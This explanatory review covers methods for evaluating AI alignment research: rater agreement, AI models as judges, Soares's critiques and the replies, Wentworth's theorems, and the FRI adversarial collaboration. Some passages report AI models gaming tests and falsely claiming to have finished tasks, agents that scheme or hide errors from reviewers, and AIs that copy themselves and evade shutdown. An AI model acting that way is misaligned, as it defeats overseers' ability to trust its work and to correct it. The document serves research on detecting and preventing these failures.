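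One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It presents two premises as facts, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because reporting someone's moral belief isn't a moral claim, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which objects that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

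To see how closely people agreed in general, Cooper and colleagues had four raters assess the same 52 critiques, with two others rating some of them. They measured the difference between two sets of ratings with this formula, in which each term is the size of the gap on that feature:

difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevant material + 0.05 × focus on a single issue

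The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often couldn't tell whether a critique made a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. If a human rater found a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings counted.

The raters' first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed, and the difference fell to between 0.06 and 0.07. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters who held opposite views of a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about its strength.

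This result is encouraging because much of the material is what Carlsmith calls conceptual, which he expects to be the hardest kind of work to evaluate. It might therefore be better to ask reviewers whether a particular objection defeats a proposal than how promising the proposal is. But the raters were a small group that included the rating system's designers, and the collection contains many plainly bad critiques. Each rater's final scores also counted towards the average, which makes the difference look smaller. The differences also cannot be compared directly with TASTE's percentages.

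### AI models as judges

If AI models could judge proposals well, an organiser could cheaply get many opinions from judges with no career to protect. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 filtered pairs. The best, Fable 5, matched the human preference 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. If 19 people had answered by tossing coins, there would be about an even chance of at least one reaching 60%.

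Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on pairs written for different questions when the model was given those questions. But the model scored only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question.

This seems to be partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Judges had instructions to ignore this, since every proposal answered its question well enough. Yet on pairs written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on it. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from five models, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Fable 5 improved to 47%, still no better than chance.

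Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one, by an average of about four points for Fable 5 and up to 25 for other models. The researchers averaged the results from both orders, but models that were sensitive to order still tended to do worse. The wording of the task could also affect the score. Opus 5 scored 51% on the main test, which asked each model to predict a particular researcher's choice, and 62% when asked for its own opinion.

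One reader objected that the human judges had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. This author thought a capable model should benefit more from extra reasoning time than from a staged conversation, but the study didn't test this. The models also couldn't search the web to check whether somebody had already done the proposed work.

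Cooper and colleagues had better results with older models. On the critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 on average, and those of GPT-5, the best model tested, by 0.21. Models could still make glaring mistakes. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, where Cooper had given 0 for all three. By the formula, that is a difference of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1, or 0.73.

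GPT-5's good score might partly reflect who wrote the critiques. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak ones, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong. Raters weren't told where a critique came from, but it was often obvious. An AI judge could therefore do well by recognising the researchers' style, which would bring back the influence of authorship that blind review tries to remove.

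Researchers are already using the ratings to test models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines their own dataset with two other benchmarks to measure how well models handle questions that experiments can't easily settle. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how closely they match a single human rater on 747 of the critiques. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the original collection, and most had no second human rating. A model trained to score well against these ratings might learn to reason better, or it might only learn Cooper's preferences.

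### Whether the preferred proposals work better

TASTE includes no results from carrying out the proposals, so it can't show that the ones the judges preferred would have taught anyone more. The ten judges came through two organisations in the same research community, the MATS training programme and the research centre Constellation. One judge supplied 38 of the 92 preferences in the benchmark. People who trained in the same places may agree because they learned the same things about what works, or because they picked up the same fashions.

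Human judges and AI models may share some taste in proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models to say which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was easier to complete. The human judges tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel and to reject those that the models considered easier. This doesn't show whether the judges were right to favour ambitious ideas. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

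Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers seven years later and found no meaningful relationship between an accepted paper's review score and its number of citations. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a relationship harder to detect, and citations are an imperfect measure of value. *TastyBench*, an early test of models' research judgement, had them predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did badly, but its creators suspected that the measure was flawed.

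A funder could get better evidence by funding a random sample of the proposals its reviewers narrowly rejected and comparing the results with those of the proposals they narrowly accepted. Outsiders could check the results if a method can be tried on current models. But for a plan that concerns AI far more capable than today's, the funder would have to rely on reviewers again to judge which project had made more progress.

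## Written criticism of research agendas by rivals and outsiders

Someone who publishes a critique of a proposal has to set out their whole argument, whereas a panel judge usually gives a score and perhaps a few comments. The proposal's author can reply in public, and readers can check the reasoning without having to trust either side. People outside a research programme are red-teaming its agenda when they deliberately search for points where its argument or method fails. Nobody has to appoint them, and many have strong views about which agendas deserve support.

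### A rival surveys the field

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed about a dozen approaches and argued that most avoided the central problem. He was running MIRI at the time, and its researchers took that problem much more seriously than most of the people he criticised did.

Soares expects that at some point an AI will rapidly become far more capable in many fields at once, and that its good behaviour won't keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for a long time human instincts served that end fairly well. Then people began to accumulate knowledge through culture, much faster than their genes could change, and invented birth control. An AI might likewise pursue what its developers want throughout training and then, once capable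 enough, pursue something else.

Soares asked how each plan would keep an AI directed at a chosen goal through this change. He thinks nobody knows how to do this even for a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. A proposal to train AI systems to be truthful didn't impress him, because he considers truth a harder target than diamond. Defining truthfulness requires specifying what the AI's operators believe, which phrasings count as manipulation, and what an honest speaker may leave out.

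He made a similar argument against ELK, in which developers train a reporter to reveal what an AI knows. The AI might gain its new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, the process of small adjustments that developers use to train it. Developers might then be unable to train away bad behaviour. The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter can't translate. If the reporter became more capable just as suddenly, developers would need a way to keep it honest through its own left turn, which is the same problem they had with the original AI.

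Soares counted nine or more approaches, including ELK, that either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He thought about three approaches that MIRI supported were trying to solve part of it, as was John Wentworth's research on abstractions. Soares disclosed that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly every researcher whose work he thought would help. It is reasonable for a funder to choose grantees this way, but it means that his praise for their work is not independent of MIRI's decision to fund them.

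### Arguing with imaginary opponents

Soares wrote most of the post as dialogues between himself and "imaginary" versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood them in important ways. The ELK dialogue features an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand the proposal. Soares showed a few of the dialogues to the people concerned, but skipped this step for most of them because it delayed publication.

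Some of the people portrayed in Soares's post replied in the comments. The imaginary Wentworth in the post admits that he mostly works on describing human values. The real Wentworth replied that this had come up in a single conversation, and that he spent most of his time on how AI systems represent abstractions. He compared that work to a much more ambitious version of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). Soares had said in the same post that sufficiently ambitious interpretability would count as an attempt on the real problem, so his mistake about Wentworth's work made Wentworth look worse by Soares's own standard.

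The alignment appendix to the truthful AI paper never offered truthfulness as a plan for solving the central problems, according to its main author. It said that researchers working on truthfulness would probably meet many of the same difficulties as other alignment researchers. But it also said that a method for making very capable AI truthful might solve alignment outright, so Soares had some excuse for treating truthfulness as a proposal.

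Stuart Armstrong is an exception. Soares couldn't work out Armstrong's views from his writing, so he showed a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to quote them instead of paraphrasing. Armstrong explained that he wanted an AI to revise its goals whenever its understanding of the world changed, so that gains in capability would bring gains in alignment. He was starting with image classifiers that detect when their training labels could mean two things. For example, if every smiling face in training also had a happy caption, the classifier should request guidance on a smiling face captioned "sad". Soares still thought this had little to do with the left turn, but readers could compare his objection with Armstrong's own words.

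In a later review of the post, one reader said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when they could have quoted the researchers' own texts. Another reader defended Soares, saying that checking every section of such a broad survey would have taken far too long, and asked whether anyone had really felt misrepresented. At least Wentworth and the appendix's author had said that the post got them wrong. A live dialogue would have caught both errors before publication.

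### The replies to Soares

Christiano answered the criticism of ELK at length. He described four ways an AI might gain abilities outside gradient descent. It might search for good plans internally, patterns of thought might compete inside it until the most successful took over, it might reason about how to think better, or it might invent new algorithms. He saw difficulties in some of these, but none that looked fatal. For example, he argued that an AI that is aligned so far will try to choose ways of thinking that keep it aligned. It could make a mistake, but people who build AI systems face the same risk, and he thought developers should help the AI avoid such mistakes, much as they would help future researchers.

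Christiano then asked Soares to describe a particular kind of thinking that would defeat ELK, as a builder asks a breaker for more detail. He thought Soares had a strong intuition about where the difficulty was but hadn't yet turned it into a story that anyone could examine.

Wentworth took Soares's side. He argued that the hard part of alignment might be finding a precise way to state the problem, in which case researchers who work only on problems they can already state would never get to it. He also thought Christiano's approach would overlook unknown dangers. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant having examples, not a formal definition. He compared himself to a cryptographer trying to stop an attacker from secretly intercepting messages between two people. A sceptic who says the real danger is the attacks nobody has thought of may be right, but hasn't given the cryptographer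 anything to work on. Wentworth called this a good reply and wrote, "I basically buy it". He had changed his mind about how to do research, though not necessarily about whether ELK would work.

Soares had combined Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo into one imaginary person, and both replied. Shah tried to restate Soares's argument as two claims: that nearly any AI with general intelligence will have the same underlying structure to its capabilities, and that at some point an AI in training will therefore switch from a muddle to clean capabilities with muddled alignment. He agreed that his own plans did little about this scenario, but he thought it unlikely and wanted to solve the problem in the cases he did expect. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Much of the remaining dispute was about how likely the scenario was, and the merits of the plans depended on that forecast.

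Another commenter traced part of the disagreement to the evolution analogy. If training an AI is like evolution, the AI could learn an enormous amount between two adjustments by its developers, just as a person learns over a lifetime while evolution acts only between generations. A sudden turn could then happen before the developers could correct it. If training is more like one person's learning, the AI would go through very many small turns as it discovers new things. Each could damage its alignment, but developers would be adjusting it throughout.

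A reader can check whether Soares described a plan fairly and whether the plan contains anything that would help with a sharp left turn, but it is much harder to check whether the turn will happen. Soares said that his view didn't predict much more advance evidence than people already had, so good behaviour from today's models wouldn't count against it. Ngo thought that someone might have an unexpected idea that made the problem easier, and he conceded that this must look unfalsifiable to Soares.

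### Outsiders reconstruct Wentworth's theorems

Unusually, a rival and a group of outsiders both examined Wentworth's agenda closely at about the same time. He had explained it the year before in an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learn to use similar abstractions. For example, a person and an AI might both learn something like the concept of a tree because the world makes that concept useful. If this is right, the AI that guards the diamond may have a concept of a diamond that people can find, and honest translation would be easier than ELK's breaker fears.

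Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, began by restating the agenda, much as Dewey had done for MIRI's. They separated the hypothesis about minds from what they called the redundant information hypothesis, which is one mathematical description of natural abstractions. Roughly, it holds that an abstraction captures information one could recover from many parts of a system. For instance, one can tell a room's temperature from the air in any corner, but not the position of a particular molecule.

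They also wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results. Lawrence Chan proved the "telephone theorem", which takes its name from the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Call the original message *M* and what the *n*th child hears *Xₙ*. Each child hears only the one before, so nobody can restore information that has already gone missing. In symbols, where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another:

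*I(M; Xₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M; Xₙ)*

The amount of information left in the message never rises and can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some value. Far enough along the line, each child passes on almost all the remaining information through features of the message that stay fixed. Wentworth calls these features deterministic constraints, and he hoped they would explain which facts about a system matter to someone far from it.

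Leon Lang proved a more difficult result, which generalises a classical theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. The original theorem concerns summaries of data that lose nothing relevant. For example, someone who wants to know how biased a coin is needs only the number of tosses and heads, however many tosses there were. Under certain technical conditions, a summary can stay this small as the data grows only if the data comes from the exponential family of distributions. Wentworth wanted a version for data points that influence each other, because the parts of real systems do. With such a result, researchers would know what form to expect an abstraction to take.

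Writing out the theorems makes it easier to see what they leave unproved. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result is about small summaries, but the telephone theorem doesn't imply that the surviving information is small. Suppose children playing telephone start with a ten-bit message and reliably pass on only whether the news is good or bad. One bit survives, and it is a good summary. If they pass on the message perfectly, all ten bits survive. The theorem is true in both cases, but in the second the "abstraction" is the whole message.

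Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and Wentworth basically agreed. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" in one passage they quoted. He had assumed that deterministic constraints would in practice involve only a few quantities, because they often do in physics. In hindsight, he thought he hadn't shown this to anyone else's satisfaction and that it might not be true in general. Authors seldom give up a claim so plainly, and the critics made it easy for him by identifying the exact step that needed support.

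The critics also doubted that Wentworth's theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different minds converge on the same abstractions. They thought it worrying that he had announced the project almost two years earlier and had been working on natural abstractions for over three. This objection is more like Soares's, since it depends on how long one expects good theory to take. Wentworth defended publishing rough arguments. He thought that researchers who don't yet know the right formal version of an idea should sketch it at the level they do know.

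Soares published a review of Wentworth's research in March 2023. He had studied it the year before, and settled for a review that fell short of the one he had hoped to write. Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions and a rare ambition to solve the whole problem, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection. He recommended Chan, Lang and Jenner's post as better and more thorough than his own. Both reviews were unfavourable, but anyone with enough mathematics can check Lang's proof line by line, whereas Soares's overall impression is of little use to a reader who distrusts him.

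The outsiders' work also gave later readers a fixed statement of the hypothesis, which made it easier to notice when the hypothesis changed. In one discussion, somebody described it as a claim about what can be proved about environments, so finding systems with different abstractions wouldn't count as evidence against it. Another reader found this confusing, because most posts, including Chan, Lang and Jenner's, describe a claim that many minds will converge, and asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

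Wentworth continued his research after the criticism. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment agendas, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on the subject. It lists a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell about abstractions that remain stable when two minds describe the world differently, work by Sam Eisenstat on a theory of concepts, and a paper on causality between levels of abstraction that Lang wrote with Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and others. Lang, one of the agenda's outside critics, has thus since contributed to the same line of research. He probably understands it even better now, but readers can no longer treat him as an outsider.

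### The plan to automate alignment research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises a plan to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research, which researchers at several laboratories have supported in some form. All four critics work at the UK's AI Security Institute. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, proposed debate, which the paper includes among the methods that may not be good enough to make the plan work.

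They describe the plan as a chain. People confirm that a first AI, Agent 0, isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them align Agent 1 and estimate the chance that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is reliable and low enough, they deploy Agent 1 and use it to work on Agent 2. Over time the agents take on more of the research. The hope is that no agent will face a problem beyond its abilities as long as each is only slightly more capable than the last.

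This version is based on proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike but doesn't match any of them exactly, so each could say that the criticism misses his own plan. Bowkis and colleagues had Clymer and Leike review the paper, along with Evan Hubinger, who had appeared as an imaginary opponent in Soares's criticism. Their comments aren't an endorsement, but the review gave them a chance to correct misunderstandings, a chance that Soares had mostly not given the people he criticized.

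Bowkis and colleagues also concede more to the plan's supporters than Soares did. They assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research and can find solutions. They argue that people could still confidently deploy a dangerous AI, because the research might contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

They argue that much of alignment research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One important example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much more capable one. In physics, researchers eventually correct such misjudgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers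 misjudge whether a powerful AI is safe, they may deploy it before discovering the mistake.

Errors can also enter when people combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. An honest agent passes every test, and a scheming agent passes each one half the time. The last column allows a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass all the tests:

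| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share a doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten tests, someone who ignores the shared theory will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90. Ninety more tests of the same kind would hardly help. The calculation is easy only if people know what the tests have in common and how doubtful it is. With thousands of papers by copies of the same model, the shared assumptions could be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the links between papers could also change suddenly if a new agent learned to do something that earlier work had ruled out.

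Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the problem to be worse in research done by AIs. Copies of a model have the same training and weights, and they could produce far more work than people can read carefully. They may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

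Critics also argue that training on human feedback concentrates an AI's errors among those that reviewers miss. This is true, but reviewers won't necessarily miss more errors in total. If an agent makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, they catch 50 and miss 50. If training then removes 40 of the obvious errors, reviewers will catch 14 and miss 46. The research has improved slightly, but reviewers may think it has improved a great deal because they see less than a third as many errors as before.

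Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with figures on models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. They don't show errors going undetected, because these errors were caught, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues also don't estimate how likely the plan is to fail.

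A supporter of the plan could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody could confirm this without already being able to judge the harder tasks, unless researchers understood generalisation well enough to predict it. Another option is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. They think this may help, but experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share hidden assumptions.

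Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could test much of this. Researchers could take a finished project whose results came out after a model's training data ends, and see whether people working with the model reach the right conclusions. They could give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, and measure how much a method of supervision helps them. Or one team could have an AI hide errors in papers, and another team could try to find them with AI assistance. If the second team found nearly all of them, supporters would have a good reply, at least for AI systems of roughly that ability. Soares's opponents have no comparable way to prove his argument wrong.

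### Organising the critics

Good criticism takes a lot of work. Soares gave up checking most of his dialogues because it was slowing him down, and three people worked together to reconstruct Wentworth's theorems. Others have tried to organise critics. In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret started a project to review Alignment Forum posts in depth, which could give an author feedback closer to a referee's report than to a comment thread. The website AI-Plans.com announced a "critique-a-thon" in September 2023. Such an event can bring in critics with no stake in any agenda, but it seems better suited to finding flaws that a careful reader can spot quickly than gaps that appear only after someone has written out a full proof.

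LessWrong has a yearly review in which readers reassess older posts and vote on them. The delay gives people criticized in a post time to respond and lets first reactions fade. One reviewer welcomed Soares's survey as a rare serious attempt to engage with other people's research. The reviewer worried that alignment was creating a class of experts whose salaries and standing depended on believing that their own work was useful, and credited Soares, who had spent years on the problem himself, with being willing to question whether the field was making progress.

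A famous critic can also discourage independent criticism, because readers who see the critic's objections first may adopt them. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to prevent this when they were considering a critique of OpenAI's plan to use AI to help with alignment research, by asking readers to write down their own views of the plan first. In March 2023, another critic of the plan objected that an AI assistant that helps a company's alignment team could also help the rest of the company, and might speed up the development of dangerous AI more than the work of making it safe.

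## Adversarial collaboration between opposing camps

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to find what would settle their dispute. When Soares surveyed the field, by contrast, he chose the question, wrote most of his opponents' responses himself, and judged how well they had answered.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the angry exchanges of articles that academic disputes tend to produce. Before collecting any data, the opponents agree on the question, the test, and what each will concede if the result goes against them. A neutral arbiter often holds them to the agreement.

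*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an adversarial collaboration between Hertwig and Kahneman, with Mellers as arbiter. People who read about a politically active woman called Linda often say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people had to say how many women out of 100 fit each description, and Kahneman disagreed. They agreed on experiments, ran them and published the results together. They still interpreted the results differently, but they were arguing about experiments that both had accepted beforehand.

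*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a further requirement that each side show it can state the other's view fairly. The paper reports the main adversarial collaboration about AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### The tournament that came first

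The study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute's researchers held from June to October 2022. They asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, to estimate the risk from threats to humanity, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

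Readers suggested reasons to give this less weight. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Another critic, who had taken part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these readers were right, a longer discussion between better-prepared people should have produced more agreement.

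### Eleven against eleven

The institute recruited 11 people for a "sceptical" group and 11 for a "concerned" one. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

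Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds). Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion became combative.

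The groups didn't get the same preparation. The organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and arranged question sessions for them with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar introduction to sceptical arguments for the concerned group. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned participants. If these arrangements biased the result, they probably made the sceptics more worried.

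They didn't. The table gives each group's estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. So even the small movement towards agreement was partly a reaction to the news.

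The medians also make the groups look more uniform than they were. By the end, the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were only 0.4 percentage points apart, while estimates within the concerned group spanned more than 50 points.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had said for itself. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one important omission. The sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, although they had made the reverse argument themselves, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

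### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions that participants spent about an hour on. To rank the questions, they needed a measure of how much each answer would matter.

An event could be alarming but so unlikely that nobody expects to learn anything from waiting for it. The study's first measure, value of information, therefore combines how far an answer would move someone with how likely they think that answer is. Call the catastrophe *U* and the possible crux *C*. The size of a move from an old probability *q* to a new one *p* is

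*K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))*

This is zero if the probability stays the same. With logarithms to base 10, the value of information is

*VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U|not C), P(U))*

where *P(U|C)* is the chance of catastrophe if the crux happens. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because many participants gave tiny probabilities, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

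In the study's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happened she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must otherwise lower it to (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65%, or 15.7%. The increase has a size of 0.0080 and the decrease 0.0027, so the question of whether an AI will do this is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217. The question is worth about 2% of that, which made it a fairly good crux by the standards of this study.

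A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The second measure, value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *K(a, b) + K(b, a)*, which simplifies to

*D = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)*

The value of discrimination is then

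*VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if it doesn't]*

Here *p* is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely the crux is, found by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. They expect to end up closer together if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

The study's best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was formerly called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The typical pair on this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

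| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Disagreement (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael 31.5%, which gives a compromise of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.467. So VOD is about 0.026, a little over 5% of their initial disagreement. Measured in percentage points, the gap between them would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.7 on average.

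If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but their disagreement would grow because Yael's worry would increase much more. They expect to agree more only because they think evaluators probably won't find these abilities, in which case Yael would become less worried. This differs from the usual picture of a crux as a fact that settles the argument in one side's favor.

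### What would change their minds

The table shows each group's median response to six of the questions. For comparison, the median estimates of the risk at the start were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
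| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

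The sceptics wanted demonstrations. Their estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the abilities in the first row, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. Members of the concerned group disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that the tests had caught the problem.

Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One question was whether three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda) would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained. This question was also the most likely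 to drive the groups apart, because nearly everyone expected the researchers not to change their minds, which would make the concerned participants more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants weren't planning simply to defer. If superforecasters became alarmed, a sceptic would assume they had seen good evidence. Still, each group would look for that evidence through experts whom the other group didn't trust.

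The participants disagreed about whether catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said it would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that an AI able to produce such growth would be dangerously powerful, while others thought that people must have learned to control it if they were getting so much useful work out of it.

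The groups' long-term forecasts were much closer. Asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the deaths of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

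A participant with the alias Teshi traced part of the dispute to what each side treats as the default. A sceptic treats survival as the default, lists the steps that lead to extinction and multiplies their probabilities, so extinction looks unlikely. A concerned forecaster treats extinction as the default and does the same with the steps that lead to survival. With five independent steps at 70% each, for example, the first method gives a 17% chance of extinction and the second gives 83%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, so the two sides have to argue about which list of steps is right.

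Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side was at fault. One thought the concerned side had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point out that nothing like it had ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them, and that if such an argument can't persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. A concerned participant could answer that those records mostly come from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

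### How well people predict their own minds

All these measures depend on people knowing how they would react to hypothetical events, and the study contains evidence that they often don't. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When the organisers asked for an hour's thought, the answer was 17%, lower than their initial estimate. The concerned group also didn't expect new policies to change their views much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had begun to take AI seriously.

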